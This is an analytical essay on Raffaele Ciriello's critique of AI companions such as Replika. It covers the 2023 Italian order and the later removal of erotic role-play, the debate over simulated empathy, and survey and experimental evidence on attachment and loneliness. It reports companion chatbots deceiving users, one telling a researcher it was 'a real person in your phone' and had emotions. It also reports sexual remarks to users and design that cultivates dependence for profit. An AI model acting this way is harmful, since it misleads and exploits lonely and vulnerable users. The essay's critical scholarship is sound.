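# Raffaele Ciriello's critique of simulated empathy and engagement-driven design in AI companions

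## AI companions, Replika and the outline of Ciriello's argument

Raffaele Ciriello is an information systems scholar at the University of Sydney and a frequent public critic of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or counsellor. Ciriello holds that these products imitate empathy without feeling any, that their makers profit when lonely people grow attached to them, and that governments should therefore regulate the makers. Much of the argument relies on the history of one app, Replika, and on what happened in early 2023 when its maker changed how the companions behaved.

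### Companions and assistants

AI companions are usually distinguished from other AI systems by their purpose. In *Understanding Human Companionship with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of research on Replika, Ekandjo counts a system as a companion if its developers built it for social conversation resembling human companionship. This excludes task assistants such as Siri and general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Companion apps typically remember earlier conversations, let the user choose a personality and adapt to the user's preferences over time.

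People do not keep to this division. Yiwei Cheng, an engineering student in Geelong, told ABC News that she had personalised ChatGPT into a flirtatious "AI boyfriend" called Chad, whom she uses for friendship, advice and some romance (*APS discusses AI chatbot companions with ABC*). *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, found people who used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. A workable definition therefore has to cover use as well as design. An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designed, or its user adopted, to simulate a close relationship. The maker's purpose still matters for Ciriello's case, because a company that sells companionship makes money directly from closeness, while for the maker of a general assistant closeness may be a by-product.

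### How Replika works and charges

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika in 2017. According to *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), its co-founder and former chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, reportedly meant it as a "digital monument" to a dead friend. *Italian DPA Clamps Down on 'Replika', An AI Conversational Agent* describes how users create an avatar and set it up as a friend, partner or mentor, and how the chatbot adapts its personality to what they tell it. Users can correct or delete particular facts that the app has stored about them. However, a guide from the telecoms company Vodafone warns that they cannot stop Luka from using their chats to improve the chatbot, or delete messages without deleting the whole account.

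Basic conversation with Replika is free. Chatting earns coins and gems, and daily use unlocks clothing or personality traits for the avatar, as in many mobile games. Users who pay get what Replika presents as a smarter companion with a better grasp of human emotion, along with voice messages, video calls and the option to change the relationship status to "Romantic Partner", which opens up adult role-play. Alaina Winters, a retired American professor who calls her Replika her husband, told ABC News that she had paid US$300 for lifetime membership after seeing an advertisement on Facebook. Phiddian (2025) notes in *AI companion apps such as Replika need more effective safety controls* that other companion apps also give away a basic version and charge for more. That Replika charges extra for romance is important later in Ciriello's argument.

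Jones reports in an article for Singapore Management University that by 2026 the company was claiming more than 42 million users. That figure does not measure how many of them still talk to their companion.

### The "lobotomy" of 2023

In late 2022, some Replika users complained that even the free version was making unwanted sexual comments, according to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, which cited press reports of tests on the app. The order temporarily barred Replika's developer, Luka, from processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante cited risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, Reuters reported in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). It objected above all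 that children were receiving replies "absolutely inappropriate to their age", and also that Luka ran no age checks and had no proper legal basis for handling children's data. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done in response and 60 days to challenge the order in court, according to GALA's *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks AI chatbot Replika*.

The order dealt only with data and applied only in Italy. Luka then made a much broader change by switching off erotic role-play, a feature many adults were paying for. Ciriello (2024), in *The AI sexbot industry is just getting started*, puts the number of subscribers before the change at over half a million and attributes the decision to fear of a regulatory backlash. Kuyda told Vice that the decision was hers, according to a blog digest with an unrelated title, *Russian spy ring in Australia busted after major counter espionage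 operation* (2023), which places the decision soon after the Italian order. The timing fits Ciriello's explanation but does not prove it.

Users called the change "the lobotomy". One wrote on Reddit that it was "equivalent to being in love, and your partner got a damn lobotomy". PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* described users mourning their companions. Forum members shared sources of support, including Reddit's suicide-watch community. In The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compared users' grief to that of romance-scam victims, who often grieve more for the person they thought they loved than for the money. Ciriello, who documented the reaction as it happened, told ABC News that he had never seen anything like it. To him it resembled the loss of a human partner, and there was talk of users contemplating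 suicide.

Forum posts over-represent the people who were most upset, so they cannot show how common such grief was among half a million subscribers. But they are good evidence that some users grieved, and research on users makes this less surprising. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology.

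Italy intervened to protect children and personal data. Adult users' grief over the lost feature came afterwards and resulted from how Luka chose to respond. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) place the grief too early when they write, in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, that Italy banned the app after users had reported dependence and grief.

Ciriello notes that the removal was temporary. The company also added safety controls in the form of a "Get Help" button, which leads to professional helplines or scripts based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and a system that flags unsafe messages. In an interview with Phiddian, Ciriello called these "superficial, cosmetic fixes" and pointed out that they came months after the Italian ruling.

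In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had no age verification until 2 February 2023, even though it had declared that minors were excluded. The age checks Luka introduced afterwards were still deficient in several respects, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*. When the Garante announced the fine, a legal challenge to it was pending and the authority had opened a second investigation into how Luka trains the underlying model.

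For Ciriello, the episode showed that a companion's makers completely control its behaviour, something users had little reason to think about while the product worked. He stresses that the makers can alter or shut down one user's "partner", and millions of others, at any moment.

### Ciriello's field and book

Ciriello studied information systems at Stuttgart and completed a doctorate at Zurich in 2017, according to the author profile at Independent Australia, and is now Senior Lecturer in Business Information Systems at Sydney. Information systems, usually based in business schools, is the study of how people and organisations use digital technology. That background suits questions about business models, but less obviously the questions about consciousness and mental health on which Ciriello's argument also depends. Ciriello has advised the New South Wales Department of Education and the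 eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dr Raffaele F. Ciriello*.

*Compassionate Digital Innovation* (Ciriello, Mathiassen and colleagues, 2025), a journal article that reviews 116 papers, sets out the broader theory behind the criticism. Ciriello and his colleagues dispute the practice of calling digital harms "unintended consequences". They think such harms come from the way digital systems distribute power and money. They propose judging new technology by the standard of compassion, defined after Schopenhauer as the altruistic recognition and alleviation of suffering, and they would put the most vulnerable people first.

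Ciriello's *Compassionate Digital Innovation*, a 156-page book that Routledge published in 2026 with a 2027 copyright date, extends this view to social media, blockchain and, in a chapter called "Compassionate AI Design", to AI. In her endorsement, Sreyna Rath summarises the book's view of companions. She calls them "emotional infrastructure shaped by loneliness, power, and profit" and says that whether they care for people or extract from them depends on design and governance as well as good intentions. Rath is not neutral, because she founded the companion app Jaimee. Ciriello had cited Jaimee to Phiddian as an example of better ethical design, while noting that it faces the same commercial pressures as its larger rivals. The example shows that Ciriello thinks a better companion is possible.

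### Three tensions in the Replika case

Ciriello and Hannon, with Angelina Ying Chen and Emmanuelle Vaast, analysed the episode in *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (2024), a ten-page paper for the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences. They used dialectical inquiry, a method that starts from opposed claims that each seem true of the same thing and examines how they relate. According to the summary in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), they studied 118 documents about Replika, made up of social media posts, news articles, academic studies and press releases. They identified three tensions from these documents.

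The *companionship-alienation irony* is that a companion may relieve loneliness during a conversation but increase it overall by drawing the user away from other people. Both effects appear among Replika's users. Vice reported that the app had helped many people cope with social anxiety and depression, while The Debrief, describing a study of 29 users, noted that human partners had become the backup option for some of them. Ciriello, Chen and colleagues (2025) later called this irony irreconcilable in *A.I., All Too Human A.I.*

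In the *autonomy-control paradox*, users want freedom to shape the relationship but also need the developer to impose ethical limits on it. The events of 2023 closely fit this description. People who received unwanted sexual comments needed Luka to exercise more control, but when it did, it took away something that other adults had chosen and paid for.

The *utility-ethicality dilemma* is the company's conflict between profit and ethical principle. Luka was selling a $70 tier that unlocked erotic role-play, on an app that did not check whether its users were children.

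Because the paper analyzes documents, it can show that these tensions run through what people wrote about Replika, but not how many users feel them or whether using the app causes isolation. The question of causation is the part of the companionship-alienation irony that matters most for policy. The paper is better read as a source of hypotheses than as a test of them. Readers also differ on how far it goes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists it among works that question whether anyone should develop AI companions at all, which is a harder line than Ciriello took with Jaimee.

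### The argument in premises

*Humanising AI could lead us to dehumanise ourselves*, an essay by Ciriello and Chen (2024), is the fullest short statement of the argument. Using the essay, the interviews and the Replika paper, the argument can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion.

1. **AI companions express empathy but feel nothing.** People feel emotions, whereas a companion's apparent empathy comes from programming that mimics empathetic language. This is simulated empathy.
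2. **Companies sell companions as if they cared, and people attach to them.** Replika's advertising is the main exhibit, and the grief of 2023 is evidence of the attachment.
3. **Attachment falls most heavily on vulnerable people and can deepen their isolation.** Ciriello has in mind people who are lonely, bereaved or going through a hard time, some of whom may come to put the companion in the place of human relationships.
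4. **Providers earn from attachment and so have reason to cultivate dependence.** A user who cannot bear to lose a companion is likely to go on paying for it.

Therefore governments should regulate the providers.

Ciriello and Chen also propose a wider "dehumanAIsation hypothesis", which holds that humanising AI puts people at risk of dehumanising themselves. The case for regulation does not depend on this hypothesis.

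That case depends mostly on the claims about isolation and incentives. Even if a companion did feel something, its maker could still sell it in ways that cut people off from their friends. Users like Cheng, who told ABC News she always knew that Chad was "just data", might still find the habit hard to give up. The claim about incentives has its own gap, because showing that a company has a reason to cultivate dependence doesn't prove that it does so.

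The step from the premises to the conclusion is also somewhat doubtful. Ciriello and colleagues reject the assumption that regulation can adequately mitigate digital harms, arguing that it treats symptoms and leaves root causes alone. On this view, regulation may still be worth having, but it won't be enough. Regulation can also be difficult in practice. In the Replika episode, the worst recorded distress came after a regulator had intervened and the company had abruptly changed its product. Rules for AI companions would therefore have to cover how a provider may change or withdraw a companion, as well as what it may sell.

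## Whether simulated empathy deceives or harms

Ciriello and Chen define empathy as responding to other people with understanding and concern. Their examples are sharing a friend's sorrow and feeling the joy of someone you care about, which only someone who can be sad or glad can do. The definition on its face describes behaviour, which a chatbot might manage, but their contrast between feeling an emotion and merely producing its language depends on the capacity to feel.

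A philosopher writing for Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, gives a stricter definition of empathy. The empathiser must feel what the other person's emotion is like, feel it because the other person does, and be aware that the feeling concerns someone else, so merely working out that a friend is upset would not count.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, distinguish cognitive empathy (grasping how someone experiences their situation), affective empathy (sharing the feeling) and empathic concern (wanting to help). They think AI is already capable of cognitive empathy to a degree, but accept that affective empathy may be beyond it because it presumably feels nothing. The linguist Emily Bender (2024) is more skeptical, arguing that language models learn only the forms of words and so don't understand what they mean. Ciriello's first premise depends only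 on AI's lack of feeling, which Tagesson and Stenseke largely concede even though they defend artificial empathy.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

An AI companion can feel nothing without deceiving its user, and it can deceive the user without harming them. Deception depends on what the user believes and who led them to believe it, while harm depends on how the user's life goes.

None of these claims implies another. Characters in a novel feel nothing, yet readers who cry over them know they are reading fiction and are usually no worse off. A patient who mistakes a sugar pill for a drug may be deceived and still feel better. Gamblers can know the odds and still ruin themselves. Ciriello and Chen sometimes combine the claims in one sentence, as when they write that companies' talk of empathy is misleading and "can take advantage of people seeking companionship". Evidence that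 the talk is misleading doesn't show how many people it hurts.

### "The AI companion who cares"

The best evidence of deception is what Luka has published about its own product. Replika's advertising calls it "the AI companion who cares". Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) quote the rest of the homepage slogan: "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side." Lott and Hasselberger (2025) report in *With Friends Like These* that in 2025 the website still offered a chat "when you need an empathetic friend". Ciriello and Chen compare the advertising with Replika's help page, which states that Replika is not sentient and merely learns from millions of interactions with users. They attribute the disclaimer to a wish to avoid legal trouble, which is plausible, though they offer no document to prove it.

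If caring involves feeling something, the advertisement and the help page cannot both be right. One of them misdescribes the product, so Luka has told its customers something false. A regulator could establish this without a theory of consciousness.

For the same reason, the contradiction is not evidence about whether a machine could ever feel. A company's denial that its product is sentient shows only the company's position, which may reflect legal advice. Ciriello and Chen bring up the hard problem of consciousness, the puzzle of how physical processes in the brain give rise to experience. This puzzle makes it difficult to prove either that a machine feels or that none ever will. Researchers also disagree about whether to try to build a machine that feels. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes a growing group who consider emotion essential to general AI, and critics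 who call artificial emotion a "relational illusion". *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) raises the possibility that authentic empathy depends on how it comes about as well as how it looks, much as a theme-park castle seems more authentic if craftsmen built it by eighteenth-century methods.

Some users seem to take "cares" literally, though Luka could reply that nobody does, just as nobody would in an advertisement for a bank. In *Digital Companionship*, the published version of the ChatGPT and Replika study described earlier, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that 27.7 per cent of 101 Replika users thought some AI was already sentient, compared with 8.9 per cent of 101 ChatGPT users. The survey doesn't show that advertising produced the belief. Replika users also scored higher on a general tendency to see human traits in machines, so people who already thought this way may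 have been more likely to choose Replika.

The companion's own messages are harder to excuse than a slogan. Monti and colleagues each used the free version for about two weeks in September 2023. One of them received the message "We are a real person in your phone". When the researcher objected, the next replies described the companion as not human but a digital being with emotions. Later versions may behave differently, but a user who had never opened the help page would have read the product's own claim that it felt something.

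### The dehumanAIsation hypothesis

Ciriello and Chen's larger worry is about what humanising AI does to people. It first appeared as a paradox in *Feels Like Empathy* (Chen, Koegel and colleagues, 2023), a paper Ciriello co-wrote for the Australasian Conference on Information Systems: by humanising AI agents, "we may inadvertently dehumanise ourselves". The paper reviewed the literature on companion chatbots and sex robots, using a framework that treats people, technology, tasks and structures as parts of one system. It concluded that artificial empathy emerges from the relations between these parts and is not a quality of the machine.

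One way this could happen, according to the Canadian writer Stephen Downes, is that a convincing enough imitation leads people to change what they mean by empathy. Downes quotes the paper's term for the result, "emergent empathy", which treats empathy as an outcome of interaction rather than an intrinsic feature of anyone. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay. On that view, a chat that leaves a lonely person feeling understood arguably counts as empathy, but the essay's definition excludes it because one party felt nothing. Chen and colleagues may have meant to describe this change in meaning without welcoming it, but their earlier paper did not establish the essay's firm line between real and simulated empathy.

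The Replika study by Ciriello and colleagues followed in January 2024 and added the companionship-alienation irony. By October the paradox had become the dehumanAIsation hypothesis. The essay suggests that people who rely on AI for emotional labour may become less tolerant of the imperfections of real relationships. Their social bonds may then weaken, and they may lose emotional skills, so that future generations grow up less empathetic. Some people may also replace human relationships with AI companions and end up lonelier.

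Ciriello and Chen write that their research suggests humanising AI can diminish our human essence. They reviewed literature and analysed documents but did not follow users over time, so they could not observe whether anyone lost abilities or friendships.

Manoli and colleagues interviewed 15 Replika users, and some of their accounts suggest that companions may reduce people's tolerance for the difficulties of human relationships. A divorced man of 43 stopped looking for human dates as soon as he started using Replika, because humans "all have baggage", but he had already decided that romance was unrealistic while he was raising a child. A retired social scientist of 71 thought companions were dangerous because they remove negotiation, and the growth it brings, from relationships. Other interviewees became more open to being around people. A woman who rarely left home because of a visible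 disability used her Replika to plan how to go out, and another felt more confident in company. Interviews with 15 volunteers cannot show which pattern is more common.

The claim that AI companions erode emotional skill is still conjecture. Testing it would mean measuring how well people read and respond to others' emotions before and after months of use, and comparing them with similar people who didn't use a companion. The claim about future generations is even further from being tested. Researchers have examined more directly whether companions replace human relationships, through surveys and trials on loneliness that also bear on who becomes attached. Nearly all the Replika users Manoli and colleagues interviewed said they would still prefer human relationships where circumstances allowed.

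Some evidence also supports the hypothesis's central link. Monti and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Shin and Kim, which found that people more inclined to humanise machines were also more prone to dehumanise other people. This correlation does not show that using a companion makes anyone colder. Loneliness might explain both tendencies, since other research that Monti and colleagues cite finds that lonely people are more likely to see human traits in non-human things.

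Other scholars reach similar conclusions. Walton College's *How Human Is Too Human?* summarises Porra and colleagues' argument that machines that routinely express emotions they cannot have may "endanger humanness", because people develop their humanness by bonding with one another. *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) warns that empathy could come to mean algorithmic convenience instead of moral engagement. These theoretical arguments make the hypothesis less unusual, but they add no observations of users.

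### Comfort from a listener that feels nothing

Many users already accept Ciriello's first premise, that chatbot empathy is simulated. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants called chatbot empathy "programmed", and most thought it lacked the resonating and caring they expect from a person. They still found parts of it worthwhile. One participant said "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" the empathy is real because that is more comforting.

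Manoli and colleagues call a related attitude "bounded personhood", in which someone is deeply attached to a companion but does not fully treat it as a person. One man described himself as married to his Replika but was "not ready" to believe that it had thoughts and emotions. All 15 Replika users interviewed said the app had helped their mental health. But they had all used it for more than three hours a week for at least a month, so the sample would have missed people who tried it and left unhappy. About a third of the interviewees across both products described serious distress, including one woman who had nightmares after her Replika introduced sexualised violence into a role-play.

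These users weaken the charge of deception, at least in their own case, but they don't show that knowledge protects anyone. In *A.I., All Too Human A.I.*, Ciriello and colleagues argue that users suppress their awareness that the companion is artificial. Even one of Monti's co-authors, who knew well how language models work, began to feel sorry for her confused and constantly apologising Replika and bought it some jeans.

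Psychologists have raised a different objection, that the listener's inner state may matter less than what the other person receives. *What LLMpathy can tell us about received empathy* examines whether text that makes people feel heard should count as a form of empathy even though its source has no emotions. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* proposes another definition of empathy for much the same reason. Ciriello and Chen could accept these papers' findings about users and keep their own definition, because a user can feel heard without anyone being concerned about them. The objection does, however, weaken any argument that the comfort is worthless because nobody feels anything.

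The psychologist Anat Perry (2023) defends something close to that inference in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. She observes that people value AI-written empathy until they learn where it came from. Part of her explanation is that human empathy is limited and takes effort, so receiving it shows that you matter to someone, whereas an AI response takes the machine no effort.

Tagesson and Stenseke, replying to Perry rather than Ciriello, argue that the value of empathy can't depend solely on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child believes in it. But the parent really does feel for the child, so the example shows only that real empathy can keep its value when the recipient doubts it, not that unfelt empathy has the same value. Their better point is that attitudes change. They cite an experiment in which people who had been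 led to believe that an AI had caring motives rated it as more empathetic.

Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an algorithm tuned to one person that responds as if that person mattered more than any other. They predict that recipients would see its care as authentic, and they point to users who already have strong feelings for AI companions. Ciriello sees danger in those users' feelings and thinks a more persuasive imitation makes the commercial problem worse. Tagesson and Stenseke do acknowledge that deception and damage to human relationships need serious attention.

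People are also paid to show empathy, and a tired nurse or therapist may say kind things without feeling them. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), published eight months before Ciriello and Chen's essay, notes that many worries about AI empathy also arise between humans. The paper's own tests suggested that ChatGPT, unlike people, neither tires of expressing empathy nor avoids expressing it to strangers. If performed concern is acceptable from a professional, it is hard to see why it should be unacceptable from a chatbot just because it is performed.

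Lott and Hasselberger, making a different point, imagine a heartless vet who treats animals excellently but only for the money. The animals still get better, but someone who discovered that a close friend had the same attitude towards them would stop thinking of that person as a friend. Whether unfelt kindness is objectionable depends on the relationship being offered. A therapist's client knows that they are paying for professional help, while Replika's slogan promises a companion who cares. The example of paid care therefore refutes any general rule against unfelt kindness, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Replika's marketing.

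Some philosophers go further and defend friendship with machines. Lott and Hasselberger discuss Kate Darling, who compares robots to pets, and Nancy Jecker, who proposes a one-sided "e-friendship" in which the person is fond of the machine without being liked back. Both accept that the machine doesn't care. Lott and Hasselberger reply that the user cannot sensibly care about the machine for its own sake, because a tool has no good apart from human purposes. On their view, Replika users could sensibly miss what they lost in 2023, but would have been confused to worry that the change had hurt the companion. They grant that companions may benefit some people, but worry that a companion that needs nothing gives its user no practice in patience or sacrifice, and may weaken the user's capacity for friendship. Their argument supports the dehumanAIsation hypothesis by better explaining how a skill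 might be lost, though still without measurements.

### A user who knows all the facts

Suppose a recently divorced man talks to a companion every evening. He has read the help page and believes it. He knows the company earns money from his subscription and could change the companion overnight. The conversations comfort him, and he sleeps better.

What this user knows doesn't change whether the system feels anything, so the claim about its feelings still stands. But the product doesn't deceive him, because even if he half-pretends in the evenings that someone is listening, he does so knowingly, and he would learn nothing new from a warning label. Luka's advertising might still mislead other customers.

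It is still unclear whether the companion harms him. So far he is better off, but that could change if he stopped ringing his friends or found that he couldn't give the companion up when he wanted to. Curry and Cercas Curry (2023), in *Computer says "No"*, argue that emotions guide how people understand the world and act in it, so soothing them without a real basis can do damage. If the man is angry because his employer treats him badly, a companion that calms him every night might help him put up with something he ought to change. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* adds that chatbots draw out personal disclosures by performing care, which can support a user's autonomy or undermine it. He could suffer these harms even if he understood them.

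So for informed users, the case against companions has to rest on harm, and only evidence about what happens to these users over time can show that harm. Proof that a companion feels nothing doesn't show that it harms them.

### Dehumanisation without deception

Monti and colleagues would say that the informed man is harmed regardless of what happens to him later. They do not cite Ciriello, but they also argue that companions dehumanise users, for a different reason. They understand care as a relation between vulnerable beings who can recognise each other's vulnerability. A companion invites the user to confide and to care, but it has no needs of its own and cannot reciprocate. They argue that this treats the user as less than human and harms their dignity, even if the user understands the technology.

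Ciriello and Chen predict that people will become less tolerant and less empathetic, which long-term studies could refute. Monti and colleagues hold that the exchange itself is wrong, so an improvement in the man's sleep would not count against their view, which makes it harder to assess. A diary cannot reciprocate either, and few people think that keeping one is degrading. Monti and colleagues answer that Replika, unlike a diary, promises a caring relationship. Their objection then depends partly on how Replika is marketed, which suggests that an honestly described companion would be much less objectionable.

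They also make two claims closer to Ciriello's. Users may get used to a severely limited kind of care and carry those habits into their dealings with other people, and companies may replace human carers with chatbots because machines are cheaper. Their own use of Replika is weak evidence for both claims, since it consists of two weeks of diaries by three researchers who used the app to study it, not because they were lonely. The diaries are better evidence of how the app holds attention. One researcher wasn't enjoying the conversation, but she watched the signal that her Replika was "texting" and stayed for another 30 minutes after her partner called her to dinner.

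Monti and colleagues accept that a self-aware user might treat Replika as a fairly safe place to practise relating to others. But they think the dehumanising aspects currently outweigh such benefits, and they worry most about how easily vulnerable people can access Replika.

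## Who becomes attached, and whether it harms them

Ciriello's third premise concerns who becomes attached to AI companions and how the attachment affects them. His own surveys provide the most detailed evidence on who becomes attached. They are weaker evidence on the effects, because a lonely person who becomes fond of a chatbot might later see other people more, less, or about as often as before. Other researchers' experiments and long-term studies address the effects more directly, though their results don't all agree.

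### Friends, sexual partners and counsellors

In their 2025 paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, *A.I., All Too Human A.I.*, Ciriello and colleagues analysed 18 interviews, 93 survey responses and 166 social media posts. Half the users saw their AI as a friend, 31 per cent as a sexual partner and 19 per cent as a counsellor. The paper describes people who enjoy personalised affection at any hour but alternate between connection and alienation. Ciriello and colleagues call this an existential irony in Nietzsche's sense, because they think the craving for simulated empathy reflects a need for meaning in a meaningless world. This is an interpretation of what users said, and the percentages would be the same if most users were simply enjoying themselves.

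ABC News had earlier reported almost the same split from 122 respondents, so the two sets of figures probably overlap. The average user was in their mid-thirties, 58 per cent were men and 40 per cent were married. Ciriello said that many were going through hard times or had been bereaved, and that many hid their AIs because of stigma, which makes these users difficult to study. In these early results, 69 per cent felt that their AI had affected their real-world relationships. Some wanted more contact with people as a result and some wanted less, so the 69 per cent can't be treated as a measure of harm without knowing how many were in each group.

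A separate study described in the same article gives the premise more support. Nan Gao, a visiting fellow at the University of New South Wales, surveyed more than 200 users, and 63 per cent noticed that they had become less interested in real-life relationships. Half said that using an AI had led to misunderstandings with people. Yet only 10 per cent thought AI could replace human relationships, and 95 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with their interactions. These are users' own impressions, but they suggest that satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether someone is withdrawing from other people.

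Alaina Winters, the retired professor with a Replika husband, Lucas, is among the satisfied users. She signed up 13 months after her wife, Donna, died, and chose a male companion so that he would not encroach on Donna's memory. They talk for about two hours a day. When Winters mentioned her arthritis, she said, Lucas responded with empathy she "had never ever received". She told ABC News that she had considered the risks of social isolation, misunderstandings and an echo chamber, and decided they were worth taking. Her social circle has grown, she said, because researchers want to interview her and fans give feedback on her blog.

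Winters is recently bereaved and strongly attached to her companion, much like the users Ciriello worries about, but she says she is better off. She is also unusual, because few people gain readers through their companion.

### Loneliness, intimacy and attachment style

In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) examined which lonely people become close to an AI. They drew on attachment theory, which holds that people have lasting patterns in close relationships. Secure people are comfortable with intimacy. Anxious people fear rejection and seek reassurance, while avoidant people keep their distance. Ambivalent people are high in both anxiety and avoidance, so they want closeness and then retreat from it.

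The survey covered 277 active users, recruited mainly from Replika communities on Reddit, Discord and Facebook. Luka permitted and supported it, although Ciriello has criticised the company. Most respondents were regular users, and 56 per cent talked to their companion several times a day. Some described deep reliance. One described a companion who "accepts me for being disabled and ugly" and who, in their shared story, pushed the user's wheelchair. Others called theirs "a toy" or a generator of stories.

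Respondents answered three sets of questions on seven-point scales:

- **Loneliness:** six questions, such as how often they felt left out or felt that no one really knew them well.
- **Intimacy with the companion:** five statements, among them "My AI companion cares deeply for me". High scores indicate artificial intimacy, a user's sense that the companion accepts, understands and cares for them.
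- **Attachment style:** twelve statements about romantic partners, such as worrying about being abandoned. These describe how the user behaves in human relationships and do not measure attachment to the AI.

Ciriello and his co-authors expected lonelier users to report more intimacy. They predicted that insecure attachment would strengthen this link and secure attachment would weaken it. They expected avoidant attachment to matter more than anxious attachment, because a companion offers closeness with little risk of rejection and few demands. They also expected older users to report more intimacy than younger ones.

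Across the whole sample, loneliness was associated with more intimacy, but older age was a stronger predictor. The standardised coefficients, which put the two on a common scale, were 0.134 for loneliness and 0.270 for age. In a later model, each year of age was associated with 0.022 points more intimacy, or about 0.9 points between people forty years apart in age.

The link between loneliness and intimacy varied with attachment style. In the table below, the slope is the difference in intimacy associated with one extra point of loneliness. The group sizes are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

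| Attachment style | Users | Slope | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Difference in intimacy between loneliness scores of 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 153 | −0.174 | −0.365 to 0.015 | 0.071 | −0.7 |
| Avoidant | 28 | 0.374 | 0.058 to 0.689 | 0.021 | +1.5 |
| Anxious | 50 | 0.097 | −0.071 to 0.265 | 0.258 | +0.4 |
| Ambivalent | 46 | 0.262 | 0.055 to 0.468 | 0.013 | +1.0 |

If two avoidant users are the same age but one scores 2 for loneliness and the other 6, the model predicts that the lonelier one will score about 1.5 points higher for intimacy (4 × 0.374). For the same gap in loneliness, it predicts a score about 1.0 points higher for the lonelier of two ambivalent users and about 0.7 points lower for the lonelier of two secure users. These are differences between people, so they don't show what would happen to one person who became lonelier.

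The secure group's result is the least certain part of this pattern. The abstract presents the link between loneliness and reduced intimacy among secure users as a paradox, but the slope misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data better support the more modest claim that loneliness and intimacy are more positively linked among avoidant and ambivalent users than among secure ones. The size of that effect is still uncertain. With only 28 avoidant users, the confidence interval in the worked example runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 points.

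The paper's attachment-style groups also don't seem to match its stated method. Ciriello and his co-authors write that they split respondents at the median, which should put about half the sample in the high group for each trait. But the reported shares add up to only 26.7 per cent high in avoidance and 34.7 per cent high in anxiety. The secure group, at 55.2 per cent, is larger than a median split would normally allow, because its members must be at or below the median on both traits. The researchers may have used another cut-off, such as the middle of the scale. Since the cut-off decides who counts as avoidant, a different one could change the slopes. The secure share also depends on the cut-off, which weakens the paper's comparison with the general population, where 50 to 60 per cent of people are secure.

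Loneliness, age and sex together explained 7.6 per cent of the variation in intimacy. Adding the four attachment styles raised this to 18.5 per cent, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The slopes also don't show which group felt closest overall, because a group with a steep slope can still have a low average. They therefore don't establish the "concentration of intimacy among insecurely attached users" that the paper's policy discussion refers to.

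The bigger limitation for Ciriello's third premise is that the survey measured intimacy, not harm. It also measured everyone only once. Lonely avoidant people may turn to companions because they find human relationships hard, or closeness to a companion may have made them lonelier. Only the second possibility would show that companions deepen isolation, and the paper acknowledges that its data cannot rule out either. The survey also did not include people who had tried a companion and given it up.

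The paper's conclusion is more qualified than the 2024 essay's prediction of greater loneliness. Ciriello, Gal and Turel reject the the view that companions either benefit everyone or harm everyone. They suggest that secure users may treat a companion as a supplement to other people. If so, the premise should cover only certain users, and the case for protecting them depends on what happens to them over time.

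### Short-term relief

Experiments give the strongest evidence that companions can help. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group, partly because about half the recruits failed a comprehension check and were excluded, but the results held when the researchers included them.

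In a larger, week-long experiment, the 314 people who finished in the chatbot group talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day. Their loneliness fell by about six points per session on average, and after chatting they were less lonely than a control group of 362 people who only answered the daily questions. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it did so in both groups, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that decline.

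De Freitas and colleagues then tested why it worked. They split 1,381 people into three groups and gave each group a chatbot built on the same language model but with different instructions. The friendly companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot limited to tasks such as grammar and arithmetic made no significant difference. Users of the companion also felt much more heard, and feeling heard accounted for more of the benefit than the chatbot's performance did. Ciriello, Gal and Turel accept that such short-term relief is real.

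Most of these participants were not established companion users. They came from general online panels and talked to a chatbot built by the researchers, who were not selling subscriptions. The experiments therefore don't show how two years with Replika affects someone who is lonely or avoidant. The marketing scholar Erik Hermann, whom the journalist Chana Schoenberger quotes, views the work favourably, but he too describes only a short-term benefit, "momentary relief from loneliness".

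William Beauchamp, chief executive of the companion company Chai, told ABC News the data were "very clear" that interacting with AI makes people feel less alone. He was defending companions in general, not answering Ciriello's argument point by point. He cited a Stanford study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom (about 3 per cent) said the app had stopped them attempting suicide. If even some of them were right, they benefited enormously.

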